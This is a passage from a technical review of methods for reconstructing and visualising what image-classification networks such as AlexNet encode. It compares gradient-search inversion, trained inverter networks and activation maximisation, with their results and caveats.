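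An image can also match the code closely but match the original pixels poorly. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) report an image error for this method that rises from 71% at pool5 to 84% at fc8. A plain grey average would have an error of about 70%.

The penalties favour smooth images with moderate pixel values and contain no information about animals or objects, so they can't have supplied a beak that appears in a reconstruction. Paired dictionaries, by contrast, did add grass colours to HOG reconstructions. The network's weights could have supplied the beak, however, because they were learned from photographs. If a code contains a high score for "flamingo", the gradient will push the image towards flamingo parts in general, even if the code kept nothing about this bird's pose. Only details specific to the photograph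 are good evidence that the code preserved them.

### What the reconstructions look like

The first few layers gave almost exact copies of the photograph. Reconstructions from the other convolutional layers were still faithful but became fuzzier with depth. From fc6 onwards, the images consisted of parts similar but not identical to those in the photograph. Some of these parts were still recognisable at fc8.

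Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the codes of an abstract pattern that doesn't belong to any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The reconstructions from every layer, including fc8, had distinctive features of the pattern. This is better evidence than the animal pictures, because the pattern has no class whose general appearance could explain the result. It suggests that the 1,000 scores together describe visual qualities as well as the object's name. In 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a photograph of a red fox and found that fc8 appeared to preserve details of an individual image, which they had not expected. These are judgements by eye, based on a handful of pictures.

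Many of the reconstructions contained large green areas, even when the original had none. The penalties treat all three colours alike, so they can't favour green. When Mahendran and Vedaldi gradually removed the smoothness penalty, the images filled with noise but the green remained. Green also appeared in reconstructions of ten more photographs that had no green patches, and in reconstructions from a network that other researchers had trained to recognise places. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore attributed the green to the networks. Green around an animal in a reconstruction is weak evidence that the photograph contained grass.

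Mahendran and Vedaldi also compared AlexNet with two other networks in their 2016 paper. They got sharper reconstructions from VGG-M, which has a similar design but more kernels and finer sampling in the early layers. VGG-VD-16 has 13 convolutional layers, compared with AlexNet's five. Images from its last three convolutional layers resembled those from AlexNet's conv5 but preserved finer details, such as the fox's nose and eyes. Some of the blur in the AlexNet images is therefore probably due to coarse sampling rather than depth itself.

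### Several reconstructions from one code

The search starts from random noise, so each run produces a different image. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the differences to study invariance. Image details that vary between reconstructions suggest an invariance, while the code probably determines those that stay the same.

Mahendran and Vedaldi compared reconstructions from pool5, fc6, fc7 and fc8, which differed more with depth. For a photograph they labelled "flamingo", the images from fc7 and fc8 contained several copies of the bird or its parts at different positions and sizes. Since all these images had codes close to the original's, they concluded that the network captures just a sketch of the objects, which is evidently enough for classification.

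In the experiments on VGG-VD-16, reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in leg position, while those from fc7 contained multiple copies of the bird or its parts. Reconstructions of an abstract pattern kept the same overall texture, but the corners, edges and colours of individual patches differed each time. At fc7, a monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the original, and the patches of the abstract pattern about 70% larger. Mahendran and Vedaldi note that a preference for large objects seems typical of VGG-VD-16, so these figures don't apply to AlexNet.

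These results don't prove that the deep layers discard position. The average feature error was 15.5% at fc7 after rectification and 8.5% at fc8, so the reconstructions didn't match the photograph's code exactly, and the remaining difference could contain information about position. The search also changes the pixels in small steps. If a head starts to form in the wrong corner, moving it may require passing through images that match the code less well, which gradient descent is unlikely to do. Dosovitskiy and Brox later used a trained network to recover approximate colours and positions from the same layers, although both are lost in Mahendran and Vedaldi's images. The variation between reconstructions therefore overstates how much the code leaves undetermined.

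### Inverting part of a code

The method can also invert part of a code by measuring the distance over only some of its numbers. In one experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi used only the central 5 × 5 positions of each grid. The penalties flatten any part of the image that doesn't affect these numbers, so what remains indicates which part of the image they depend on.

A single number in conv3 depends on a patch 99 pixels wide, and neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart, so the central five positions in a row depend on an area at most 99 + 4 × 16 = 163 pixels wide. For conv5, the maximum is 163 + 64 = 227 pixels, the full width of the image. In some layers, the reconstructed area was significantly smaller than this maximum. This is plausible, because a pixel near the middle of a patch can affect the result through many more kernels than a pixel at its edge. However, the penalties also tend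 to flatten areas with only a weak effect, so the pictures may make the area look smaller than it is.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also inverted the two halves of CaffeNet's early layers separately. Krizhevsky and colleagues had divided AlexNet between two graphics processors, and CaffeNet keeps this division as two groups of kernels that remain independent until after conv2. Inverting one group produced images with colours and gradual changes in brightness, while inverting the other produced sharper edges with little colour, although nothing in the training explicitly encouraged this difference.

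The separation also shows that inverting only part of a code can be misleading. A colourless reconstruction from one group doesn't mean that the layer has lost the colour, because the other group may have kept it. The same caution applies to inverting single neurons or small groups in the fully connected layers.

### Checks in the 2016 journal paper

In the longer paper of 2016, Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether their reconstructions were reliable, using a somewhat revised method. It now shifted the image randomly by a few pixels at each step, adapted the step size for each pixel value, and ran for 300 steps plus 50 finer ones. They also fixed the weights of the penalties and multiplied the distance between the codes by a factor C. A large C gives matching the code more weight relative to the regularisation. For AlexNet, they used C = 300 for the early layers and reduced it in stages to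 C = 1 from pool5 onwards.

With a large enough C, the feature error stayed between 10% and 20% even at the deepest layers. Strong regularisation greatly increased the error for the early layers but had little effect on the deep ones. This error is the squared distance divided by the squared length of the target code, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2014.

They then checked whether reconstructions differed because some searches had got stuck in poor local minima. For each of 24 photographs, they ran the search from 24 random starting images and compared the final errors. At every setting except C = 1, the standard deviation of the errors was about 0.02 or less, so the reconstructions of a photograph matched its code about equally well. This supports treating them as equally valid pre-images. However, C = 1 is the setting they used for pool5 and the fully connected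 layers, where the reconstructions differ most.

For those layers, they relied on a second check, which was whether AlexNet gave the reconstruction the same label as the original photograph. With suitable regularisation, the labels agreed in over 80% of reconstructions in most cases, even for some odd-looking images from the deepest layers, so the remaining error was usually too small to change the label. This is a fairly easy test at fc8, because the label is the class with the highest of the 1,000 scores that the reconstruction is optimised to match. Agreement also doesn't make an image a good likeness, because the network gives confident labels to fooling images too.

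Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked the prior by comparing the brightness changes in 100 photographs and their reconstructions. Photographs characteristically have many small changes and a few large ones. A little regularisation brought the reconstructions from early layers closer to the originals in this respect, and stronger regularisation worked better for the intermediate layers. For the deepest layers, the strength made little difference by this measure, so the researchers turned to human judgement.

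Mahendran and Vedaldi recruited 13 people who were unfamiliar with this line of research, some of whom were also unfamiliar with computer vision. They reconstructed 25 photographs from four points in AlexNet: the first pooling step, conv3 after rectification, pool5 and fc8. They made three versions of each reconstruction, with no regularisation, weak regularisation (C = 100) and strong regularisation (C = 1). Participants saw two versions of the same reconstruction at a time and chose the one "whose content is more easily understood". The researchers randomised the order and discarded each person's first five choices as practice.

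At all four points, people preferred at least some regularisation to none, and for the very deep layers they clearly favoured the strong version. This agrees with the choice Mahendran and Vedaldi made by eye in 2014. But the participants only compared versions. Unlike people in the HOG study by Vondrick and colleagues, they never had to identify what was in the picture, so even the preferred fc8 images may have been hard to recognise.

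## Dosovitskiy and Brox train a network to invert AlexNet, 2015

In 2015, Dosovitskiy and Brox, at the University of Freiburg, trained a second network, the inverter, to turn codes into images, instead of searching for each image separately. They computed the codes of ImageNet training photographs at one layer of CaffeNet and trained the inverter to predict each photograph from its code. They kept CaffeNet's weights fixed and trained a separate inverter for each layer.

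Mahendran and Vedaldi search for an image whose code matches the target code, using hand-made penalties to keep the image natural. Dosovitskiy and Brox instead train the inverter to match the original image's pixels, without such penalties. The inverter learns its natural image prior from the training photographs, which show what colours and shapes usually go with a given code.

Training an inverter takes a long time, but the finished network needs only about 5 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor. The search took 6 seconds, 1,200 times as long. An inverter also doesn't need the gradient of the code with respect to the pixels, so Dosovitskiy and Brox could invert local binary patterns (LBP), a descriptor that records which of a pixel's eight neighbours are brighter than it. These yes-or-no comparisons give a search no useful gradient to follow. Dosovitskiy and Brox pointed out that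 recordings from a real brain present the same obstacle.

### Why squared error gives an average

Let f(φ) be the image that the inverter produces from a code φ. Training adjusts the inverter's weights to minimise the total squared error over the training photographs xᵢ:

Σ ‖xᵢ − f(Φ(xᵢ))‖².

With a large enough training set, this comes close to minimising the expected error over all natural images. One can then work out the best output for each code separately. Suppose many possible photographs share the code φ₀. Let m be their average, weighted by how likely each one is, and let E stand for the same weighted average of any other quantity. If the inverter outputs an image g for this code, its expected error is

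E‖x − g‖² = E‖x − m‖² + ‖m − g‖².

To see this, write x − g as (x − m) + (m − g) and expand the square. The cross term, 2(m − g)·E(x − m), is zero because deviations from an average cancel out. The output g then appears only in ‖m − g‖², which is smallest when g equals m, the expected pre-image.

Bishop (1994) showed in *Mixture Density Networks* that the same result holds for any sufficiently flexible network trained on squared error. He also noted that the remaining error is the variance of the targets around their average. For an inverter this is E‖x − m‖², which measures how much photographs with the same code differ.

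These differences appear in the output as blur. Suppose the photographs with a certain code all show a white bird on grass, but the edge of its wing is equally likely to fall at any of ten neighbouring pixels. Each photograph has a sharp edge, but their average fades from white to green over ten pixels. The grass stays green because it is green in every photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore treat the amount of blur as a measure of the layer's invariance. Whatever remains visible in the image is what one can confidently infer from the code.

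The average covers only natural images. Fooling images and adversarial perturbations can mislead a search, but they have almost no weight in the average because they almost never occur among photographs.

In practice, the inverter only approximates the expected pre-image. As Dosovitskiy and Brox later pointed out, the training data contain just one photograph for each code, so the inverter has to generalise from photographs with similar codes. An inverter that is too small or poorly trained will also blur details that the code does determine. When they trained a larger fc6 inverter on the same pixel error in 2016, the image error fell from 51% to 46%, so some of the blur in the 2015 images came from the inverter. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) similarly attributes earlier failures to reconstruct images from class scores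 to "less powerful inversion machinery", not to a loss of detail in the scores. The code therefore probably determines more detail than a blurred reconstruction shows.

### The fc8 inverter

The inverter for fc8 has to produce an image from 1,000 class scores. The table lists its steps.

| Step | Shape of output | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| fc8 code | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| three fully connected layers | 4,096 each | 4,096 |
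| rearrangement into grids | 4 × 4 × 256 | 4,096 |
| up-convolution 1 | 8 × 8 × 256 | 16,384 |
| up-convolution 2 | 16 × 16 × 128 | 32,768 |
| up-convolution 3 | 32 × 32 × 64 | 65,536 |
| up-convolution 4 | 64 × 64 × 32 | 131,072 |
| up-convolution 5 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 |

The fc8 code has no spatial layout, so the fully connected layers have to create one. They contain about 38 million of the inverter's 40 million weights. The last of them has 4,096 outputs, which form 256 grids of 4 × 4 values, a very coarse description of the image.

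Each up-convolutional layer then doubles the width and height. It replaces every value with a 2 × 2 block, with the value in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. It then slides 5 × 5 kernels across the enlarged grid, filling the gaps with combinations of nearby values. A "leaky" ReLU follows each layer, leaving positive values unchanged and multiplying negative ones by 0.2 instead of setting them to zero.

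The inverters for fc6 and fc7 have the same design. For pool5, whose code already has a 6 × 6 grid, three convolutional layers replace the fully connected ones, and five up-convolutions enlarge the grid to 192 × 192 pixels. The pool5 inverter can therefore show somewhat finer detail than the others, regardless of what the codes contain. Dosovitskiy and Brox enlarged all the reconstructions to AlexNet's input size before measuring their error.

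They trained the inverters on batches of 64 photographs with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Shallower inverters went through the training set about 15 times and deeper ones up to 60 times.

### Colours that the code doesn't contain

Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained inverters for HOG, SIFT and LBP. Their HOG inverter had an image error of 0.24, less than half that of HOGgles or Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. They acknowledged that this was expected, because their method explicitly minimises this error.

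Dosovitskiy and Brox computed the descriptors from greyscale images but trained the inverters to predict the colour originals. The inverters often coloured sky, sea, grass and trees correctly, but sometimes left people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. The HOG inverter also recovered the overall brightness of regions, although HOG's normalisation should remove it. To check whether the inverter was using a trace of absolute brightness that had survived the normalisation, they multiplied the brightness of the input by 10 and by 0.1. The reconstruction hardly changed, so they concluded that it was not. They suggested that the inverter adds up brightness changes across the image and uses what the picture shows.

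Like the paired dictionaries, the learned prior can add plausible colours that are missing from the code. Correct colours in a reconstruction from AlexNet are therefore good evidence that the code contains colour information only if they differ from what the prior would predict.

### Reconstructions from AlexNet

Reconstructions from the convolutional layers looked very similar to the photographs but lost fine detail with depth. Quality dropped most clearly between pool5 and fc6, where the image error rose from 35% to 51%. The error rose only to 58% by fc8, while a plain grey average had an error of about 70%. The images from fc7 and fc8 were blurry, but the colours and the approximate positions of large objects were still right. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the deep layers are much less invariant to colour and pose than one might expect.

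This evidence about position is strongest when the object is in an unusual place. Photographers tend to put the main subject near the middle, so the prior alone could place many objects roughly correctly.

To test colour more directly, Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. They report that CaffeNet labelled the red apple "pomegranate" with 93% confidence, the green one "Granny Smith apple" with 99% and the blue one "croquet ball" with 96%. The inverter reconstructed the colours precisely from the fc8 codes. Apples are rarely blue, so a prior about apples could not have supplied that colour.

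However, the labels changed along with the colour, and a label can suggest a colour, as "Granny Smith" suggests green. Dosovitskiy and Brox therefore gave the inverter two altered versions of each code, one with all but the five largest scores set to zero and one with only those five set to zero. The quality of the reconstruction depended little on the five largest scores and much more on the other 995. They found the same with other photographs.

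The result without the top five scores is more convincing than the result with only those five. If an inverter still produces a good image without them, the other 995 scores must contain the information it needs. A poor image from only five scores is harder to interpret, because the inverter wasn't trained on codes with 995 zeros and might handle them badly. Five scores are also far fewer than 995, so the test doesn't show that a single high score is less informative than a single low one.

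Dosovitskiy and Brox connect the result with "dark knowledge", Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues' name for the information in the small probabilities that a network assigns to classes other than its top prediction. For Caffe's sample photograph of a cat, for example, the 10% probability of "red fox" suggests something about the animal's fur or face that the label "tabby cat" doesn't. Hundreds of such probabilities could together describe an object's colour and surroundings. Dosovitskiy and Brox treat the fc8 scores and the class probabilities as equivalent here, which is nearly true, because the probabilities determine the scores up to a constant added to all of them.

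Rathjens, Reyhanian and colleagues repeated the recolouring test on two newer networks in *Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024). They trained a chain of small inverters, each of which undoes one stage of the network. In DETR, which locates objects in a picture, the altered colours faded with depth. Reconstructions from one of the last stages showed red stop signs and red or yellow apples, whatever colour the researchers had given them. In ViT, an image classifier, the altered colours survived throughout. Recolouring whole images lowered ViT's accuracy but not DETR's. An inverter trained on squared error therefore doesn't automatically reproduce altered colours, so the blue apple is better evidence that AlexNet's fc8 code contains colour.

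Rathjens and colleagues also trained one DETR inverter on the full set of class scores and another on the top class alone, so that each inverted the kind of code it was trained on. Images recovered from the top class alone could contain things that were not in the scene, such as a dark, person-like shape beside a horse.

### Retraining AlexNet as an autoencoder

AlexNet's deep layers might lose detail because they are too small to hold it, or because classification doesn't require it. To separate the two causes, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders, in which one network turns an image into a code and a second turns the code back into the image. They used AlexNet up to a given layer as the first network and an inverter as the second. This time, they trained AlexNet's weights along with the inverter's, only to reduce the pixel error.

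An autoencoder's fc6 code still has 4,096 numbers, so its remaining error indicates how much the network's size and structure limit the reconstruction. The difference between its error and the ordinary inverter's gives an estimate of how much information AlexNet discards because it was trained as a classifier.

In the deeper layers, the autoencoder's reconstructions were much better than those from the original AlexNet. They were almost perfect from pool5, and those from the fully connected layers were blurred, but far less than AlexNet's. Most of the detail missing from AlexNet's pool5 reconstructions is therefore due to its training objective, while in fc6 to fc8 the limited size of the code also contributes.

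Dosovitskiy and Brox describe the autoencoder's quality as an upper bound for their inverters, but their results show that it isn't a strict measure of information. The autoencoder for conv1 had a high error, and the best reconstructions came from conv4. Yet AlexNet computes conv4 from conv1, so conv1 must contain all the information about the image that conv4 does. They attribute the worse reconstructions from conv1 to the layer losing much of the image when it moves its kernels four pixels at a time and then pools, and to the deeper networks learning a better prior for filling in what is missing. When they removed the four-pixel step, the autoencoders' error fell considerably.

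The gap between the autoencoder and the ordinary inverter may overstate how much information classification training destroys. Training the autoencoder's two halves together lets them adapt to each other, so the code becomes easier to decode as well as more informative. The original AlexNet code may contain details in a form that the ordinary inverter can't use.

Rathjens and colleagues found a similar conflict between the two goals. They retrained DETR and ViT, varying how much weight training gave to reconstruction and to the original task. As they put less weight on reconstruction, the reconstructed images got worse and the networks got better at detecting or classifying objects.

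### On-off patterns in fc6

To find out how the deep codes represent an image, Dosovitskiy and Brox altered the codes and looked at how the reconstructions changed. If changing a property of a code hardly affects the image, the inverter doesn't rely on that property.

They first binarised each code, giving every non-zero value the same magnitude but keeping its sign. They chose the magnitude so that the length of the code stayed the same. For example, the code (0, 3, 0, 4) has a length of 5 and becomes approximately (0, 3.54, 0, 3.54). In rectified layers such as fc6 and fc7, which have no negative values, this preserves only which neurons are active.

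Binarisation hardly changed the reconstructions from fc7, and changed those from fc6 even less. Almost all the information that the inverter uses at fc6 is therefore in which neurons are active, a pattern that takes up at most 4,096 bits, or 512 bytes. The result surprised Dosovitskiy and Brox, although other researchers had already found that binarised codes work well for classification.

In the other alteration, they set a random half of the code's values to zero and rescaled the rest to restore the code's length. AlexNet had been trained with similar random deletions in fc6 and fc7, a technique called dropout, which discourages a network from relying on any single neuron. Dropout damaged the reconstructions more than binarisation did, even in these two layers. This makes sense if the on-off pattern carries most of the information, because dropout switches off half the active neurons while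 binarisation leaves the pattern intact.

Dosovitskiy and Brox then combined deletion with binarisation. Deleting a random half of the values before binarising substantially worsened the reconstructions from fc6 and fc7, but deleting the smaller half of the non-zero values had only a slight effect. In most other layers, deleting the smaller values first gave better results than binarising the whole code, probably because binarisation sets barely active and strongly active neurons to the same level, and deleting the weak values avoids this distortion. For fc6 and fc7, Dosovitskiy and Brox suggest that the size of an activation may indicate how important the neuron is, even if its exact value matters little for the image.

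The autoencoders' codes, by contrast, were very sensitive to both alterations. Dosovitskiy and Brox concluded that the binary code emerges only when a network is trained on classification with dropout. They didn't test AlexNet with only one of the two, so their comparison doesn't show whether the classification objective or the dropout is responsible.

### Codes that belong to no photograph

An inverter produces an image from any list of numbers of the right length, including lists that AlexNet would not compute from any photograph. Dosovitskiy and Brox used this to explore lists between and beyond those computed from real images.

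Dosovitskiy and Brox took the codes φ₁ and φ₂ of two photographs and inverted mixtures (1 − t)φ₁ + tφ₂, with t going from 0 to 1. At pool5, the result looked like one photograph laid over the other, while at fc6 one image smoothly changed into the other. The pool5 code describes what is at each position in the image, so a mixture describes two things in the same place. Part of the difference may come from the inverters, because the fc6 inverter has three fully connected layers that can rearrange the whole picture, while the pool5 inverter works mostly on local patches.

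Next, Dosovitskiy and Brox made up random codes. They recorded how often each neuron took each value over 4,096 images, then drew a value for every neuron independently, keeping the proportion of active neurons realistic. They call the assumption that neurons are independent "very strong and wrong". The images produced from these codes had low contrast, so they doubled every neuron's value, which increased the contrast without otherwise changing the images. Random pool5 codes produced something like abstract art, whereas codes for the fully connected layers produced much more realistic images.

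These codes describe no scene, so any realism in the images must come from the learned prior. A realistic image is therefore weak evidence of what a code contains. Images from the autoencoders' random codes looked much less natural. Dosovitskiy and Brox took this as a sign that inverting the original AlexNet codes requires a strong learned prior, while inverting the autoencoders' codes depends less on one.

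Finally, they activated one neuron and set all the others in the layer to zero. For fc8, each resulting image corresponds to a class, such as "school bus". The images looked more like an average of all the photographs in the class than a typical example of it. Only some were fairly easy to interpret. Unlike activation maximisation, this method doesn't look for the image that activates the neuron most strongly.

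If no natural image produces these codes, there are no photographs to average, so the theory behind the inverter doesn't cover them. Mahendran and Vedaldi raised this objection in 2016 against using HOGgles to visualise the weights of an object detector. The weights include negative numbers, which HOG codes never do, and even without the negative numbers there is usually no matching image. For such cases Mahendran and Vedaldi preferred activation maximisation, which needs only a score to maximise, not a valid code.

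### The dispute over averages

Dosovitskiy and Brox's results conflict with those of Mahendran and Vedaldi, whose reconstructions from the deep layers are sharper. Dosovitskiy and Brox write that colour and position are "completely lost" in those sharper images, and that their own reconstructions, though blurry, preserve both.

The trained inverter provides better evidence of whether the code contains colour. If a network can recover a blue apple's colour from 1,000 scores, the scores must contain information about that colour. A search that produces the wrong colour shows only that some image with the wrong colour has nearly the same code.

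Both results can be correct, because the methods cover different sets of images. The search can reach any image that its simple penalties allow, including scrambled ones that no camera would record. The inverter averages only over natural photographs. A code may be enough to determine an object's colour if the image must be a photograph, but not if it could be any possible image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi wrote in 2014 that training a second network as an inverse was complicated because the inverse is usually not unique. In 2016, citing Dosovitskiy and Brox's method among others, they accepted that such networks can be much faster. But they argued that an "average pre-image" may be less useful than a sample of different pre-images for finding out what a code does not determine about an image. They wanted images that differ from the original but have the same code, so they measured success by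 the distance between codes rather than between pixels.

In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox described the two methods as different kinds of inverse. The search looks for an image whose code matches the given code, so that Φ(Φ⁻¹(φ)) ≈ φ. The trained inverter is trained to return the original image, so that Φ⁻¹(Φ(x)) ≈ x. When many images share a code, an inverse can match the code without recovering the original image.

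The average of several photographs with the same code may not have that code itself, just as averaging the robot arms' angles put the hand in the wrong place. If half the photographs with a certain code show a red car and half a blue one, the average shows a purple car, which may have quite a different code. This effect can be large. When Dosovitskiy and Brox fed reconstructions from the larger fc6 inverter of 2016 back into AlexNet, the distance between a reconstruction's code and the original's was on average 79% of the distance between the codes of two different photographs. For Mahendran and Vedaldi's images, the figure was 19%.

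The average also doesn't show what the alternatives are. A grey patch could mean that all the photographs with this code have a grey wall there, or that they have many different colours there that average to grey. The training error doesn't distinguish these cases for a particular image, because it only gives the variance averaged over all codes.

Minimising pixel error favours such grey patches, as Dosovitskiy and Brox illustrated in 2016 with black and white stripes. If a reconstruction has perfect stripes but shifts them by one stripe width, every pixel is wrong by the full difference between black and white. A plain grey image is wrong by only half as much at every pixel, despite containing no stripes. Rathjens and colleagues saw the same tendency in DETR, where inverters trained directly on pixel error filled in missing information with grey, structureless regions. Their chains of small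 inverters produced recognisable objects from the last stages, but with a higher pixel error than the dataset's average image.

Mahendran and Vedaldi's criticism is therefore justified when the question is what a code does not determine about an image, although their own reconstructions are not a fair sample of natural pre-images either. A better answer would be a set of realistic photographs that all have the same code. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox called this an important direction for research but did not attempt it. They explained that simply adding random noise to the inverter's input doesn't work, because nothing in the training forces the inverter to turn different noise into different images. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) addresses the problem by modelling a probability distribution over the possible inputs instead of predicting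 their average.

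## Activation maximisation with hand-made priors, 2015 to early 2016

A trained inverter needs a complete code as its input, which makes it a poor tool for finding out what a single neuron responds to. For that purpose researchers kept using gradient searches, and in 2015 they developed better natural image priors to go with them. The general objective is to find the image x that maximises

Φⱼ(x) − R(x).

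Here Φⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, and R(x) is the sum of the penalties for unnatural features. Simonyan and colleagues had used only an L2 penalty in 2013.

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, replaced the penalty with an operation r that makes the image slightly more natural. Each step raises the activation and then applies r:

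x ← r(x + η ∂Φⱼ/∂x),

where η is the step size. This is more flexible than a penalty, because r can be any operation on an image, such as setting the faintest pixels to zero.

### Blur and clipping

Yosinski and colleagues tried four operations with a near-copy of AlexNet. The first, decay, multiplies every pixel value by a number slightly below 1. It works like the L2 penalty and stops a few extreme pixels from dominating the image.

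The second is a Gaussian blur, which removes the fine, busy patterns that gradient ascent tends to produce. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively trace these patterns to uneven activations in conv1, where the five edge detectors for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90 and the five for the finest had an average of 5.4. A conv2 neuron that uses both kinds probably needs larger weights for the fine ones. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would favour fine patterns.

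Even after decay and blur, patterns still cover the whole image, because nearly every pixel can raise the activation a little. Two clipping operations clear the background. One sets the pixels with the smallest values to zero. The other does the same to the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring each contribution exactly would take a separate run of the network for each of the 51,529 pixels, so the program estimates it as

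|Σ x_c · ∂Φⱼ/∂x_c|,

summed over the pixel's three colour values x_c. If only the red value differs from zero, at 20, and its derivative is 0.01, setting the pixel to zero would change the activation by about 0.2.

Yosinski and colleagues tested 300 random combinations of regularisation strengths and chose four that complemented each other. The one they judged best used very weak decay, a blur at every fourth step and no clipping. They could guess the class from a set of these images in nearly every case, but they had selected the images themselves. Mahendran and Vedaldi showed the first few neurons of each convolutional layer in VGG-M instead of picking good examples, and many of the patterns were hard to name.

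The method can reveal responses that are not apparent from the photographs that activate a neuron most strongly. One conv5 neuron responded most strongly to dog faces, and none of its top nine photographs contained flowers. However, flowers were partly visible in its synthetic images, and the neuron also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of a webcam.

Blur also softens real edges. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen and colleagues instead reduced total variation, because this can smooth an image while keeping its edges sharp. After each step that raised the activation, their program made 100 small adjustments to find a nearby image with less total variation. This prior alone gave fairly good images, but the colours remained unnatural and parts of objects appeared several times.

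### Random shifts

In June 2015, three Google employees described similar experiments in the blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). They started from random noise and adjusted it towards a class such as "banana". This worked poorly until they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" always included a muscular arm, and they suggested that the training photographs had perhaps never shown a dumbbell without one. An object in such an image may therefore be something that usually accompanies the class in those photographs.

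Two weeks later they released their code with a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). The program in the accompanying notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, uses a trick called jitter. At each step, it shifts the image by a random distance of up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, computes the gradient, updates the image and shifts it back.

Jitter helps because AlexNet's conv1 kernels move four pixels at a time, so without shifts each pixel always has the same position relative to the kernels. With random shifts, a pattern has to raise the activation at many alignments. Mahendran and Vedaldi used shifts of up to seven pixels for fc8 and got larger and crisper structures for AlexNet's "tree frog" neuron.

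Nguyen and colleagues saw no improvement when they added jitter to total variation. This may be because their version of total variation already preserved sharp edges, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's quadratic penalty blurs them. Jitter also did not correct the unnatural colours or the repeated parts.

### Patches from real photographs

Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, traced the unnatural colours to the network's weak response to broad, gradual changes in an image. To demonstrate this, they started Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion method from copies of a photograph with the red, green and blue values swapped. The resulting images looked like pop art, yet their pool5 codes differed from the photograph's by less than 1%. Dosovitskiy and Brox found that colours could be recovered from deeper layers, so the photograph's colours may still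 be recoverable from its pool5 code.

Penalties on extreme values or on differences between neighbours can't correct the colours, since an evenly purple sky satisfies both. Wei and colleagues added a penalty for patches that look unlike real ones:

Σ ‖I_p − D_p‖².

I_p is a patch of the image being made, and D_p is the most similar patch in a database of photographs. The program first adjusts both for overall brightness and contrast. It then alternates between finding the closest patches and changing the image to resemble them.

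For inversion, they built a database of a million patches, each stored with the pool5 numbers at its position, so that they could look up patches using the code alone. They tested the method on 100 ImageNet photographs and compared only reconstructions that matched the code closely. The error was the pixel distance to the original divided by the original's vector length. Mahendran and Vedaldi's method had an error of 0.51 when it started from noise and 0.45 when it started from an image built from the patch database. The patch penalty reduced the error to 0.32, so most of the improvement came from using the patches throughout the search and not just at the start.

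For activation maximisation, Wei and colleagues took the patches from photographs of the class being visualised. The images looked more natural, but using these patches makes them harder to interpret. If the patches for "orange" come from photographs of oranges, an orange colour in the result is weak evidence that the neuron responds to that colour.

### One objective for inversion, activation maximisation and caricature

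In their 2016 journal paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi used one objective for several kinds of image. The search minimises

R_α(x) + R_V(x) + C·ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀),

where the first two terms are their penalties on extreme values and on differences between neighbouring pixels. C sets the weight of the last term, and ℓ compares the image's code with a chosen list of numbers Φ₀. For inversion, Φ₀ is the code of a photograph and ℓ is the squared distance between the codes, divided by ‖Φ₀‖². For activation maximisation, they replaced the distance with an inner product:

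ℓ = −⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ / Z.

The inner product multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. If Φ₀ is 1 for neuron j and 0 for all the others, the inner product is Φⱼ(x), and minimising ℓ maximises that neuron's activation. Z is a constant that keeps the term at a similar size across networks and layers.

Expanding the squared distance makes the relation between the two versions clear:

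‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² = ‖Φ(x)‖² − 2⟨Φ(x), Φ₀⟩ + ‖Φ₀‖².

The last term is constant, and the first penalises codes that are too large. The inner product has no such penalty. With Φ₀ = (3, 4), an exact match has a distance of 0 and an inner product of 25. The code (6, 8) is worse by distance, at 5, but better by inner product, at 50. Maximising the inner product therefore pushes the code past the match where inversion would stop. This makes the limit on pixel values more important, especially in networks without normalisation, where raising the contrast also raises the activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi added a hard limit to their earlier penalty.

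The third kind of image is a caricature, which exaggerates whatever a layer detects in a photograph x₀. Here Φ₀ is the photograph's code with negative numbers set to zero, and the search starts from the photograph instead of noise.

The idea comes from *Inceptionism*, where Mordvintsev and colleagues described the instruction to the network as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" If a cloud slightly resembles a bird, each step increases the resemblance until a detailed bird appears. Their program maximises the length of a layer's whole code, so each neuron's weight changes along with the image. Mahendran and Vedaldi's version keeps the weights fixed at the values from the original photograph.

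### Images from fc8 and caricatures of a fox

Mahendran and Vedaldi maximised the fc8 scores of several classes, including "black swan" and "goose", in AlexNet, VGG-M and VGG-VD-16. They could easily identify parts of the object in every image, and sometimes whole objects, but the pieces were "fragmented and scrambled". As in their inversion experiments, the images from VGG-M were considerably sharper than those from AlexNet, so a blurry goose from AlexNet doesn't mean that the neuron responds to a blurry goose. VGG-VD-16 produced larger objects with paler colours and finer textures, such as a bird's feathers or a frog's rough skin.

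The caricatures came from VGG-M and VGG-VD-16, not AlexNet. For a photograph of a red fox, VGG-M's first layers only intensified the colours. Conv2 emphasised long lines, conv4 round shapes and conv5 the fox's head. The fully connected layers produced mixtures of fox heads, including several in the background where the photograph had none. The search began with a complete fox in a natural position, so a poor starting point can't explain the extra heads. Adding them must have increased the inner product, at least when they formed.

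### Multifaceted feature visualisation

A class neuron has to respond to photographs that look very different from one another. The "grocery store" neuron, for example, should respond to both rows of fruit and a shopfront. If the search starts from random noise, fruit may start to form in one corner of the image and a shopfront in another.

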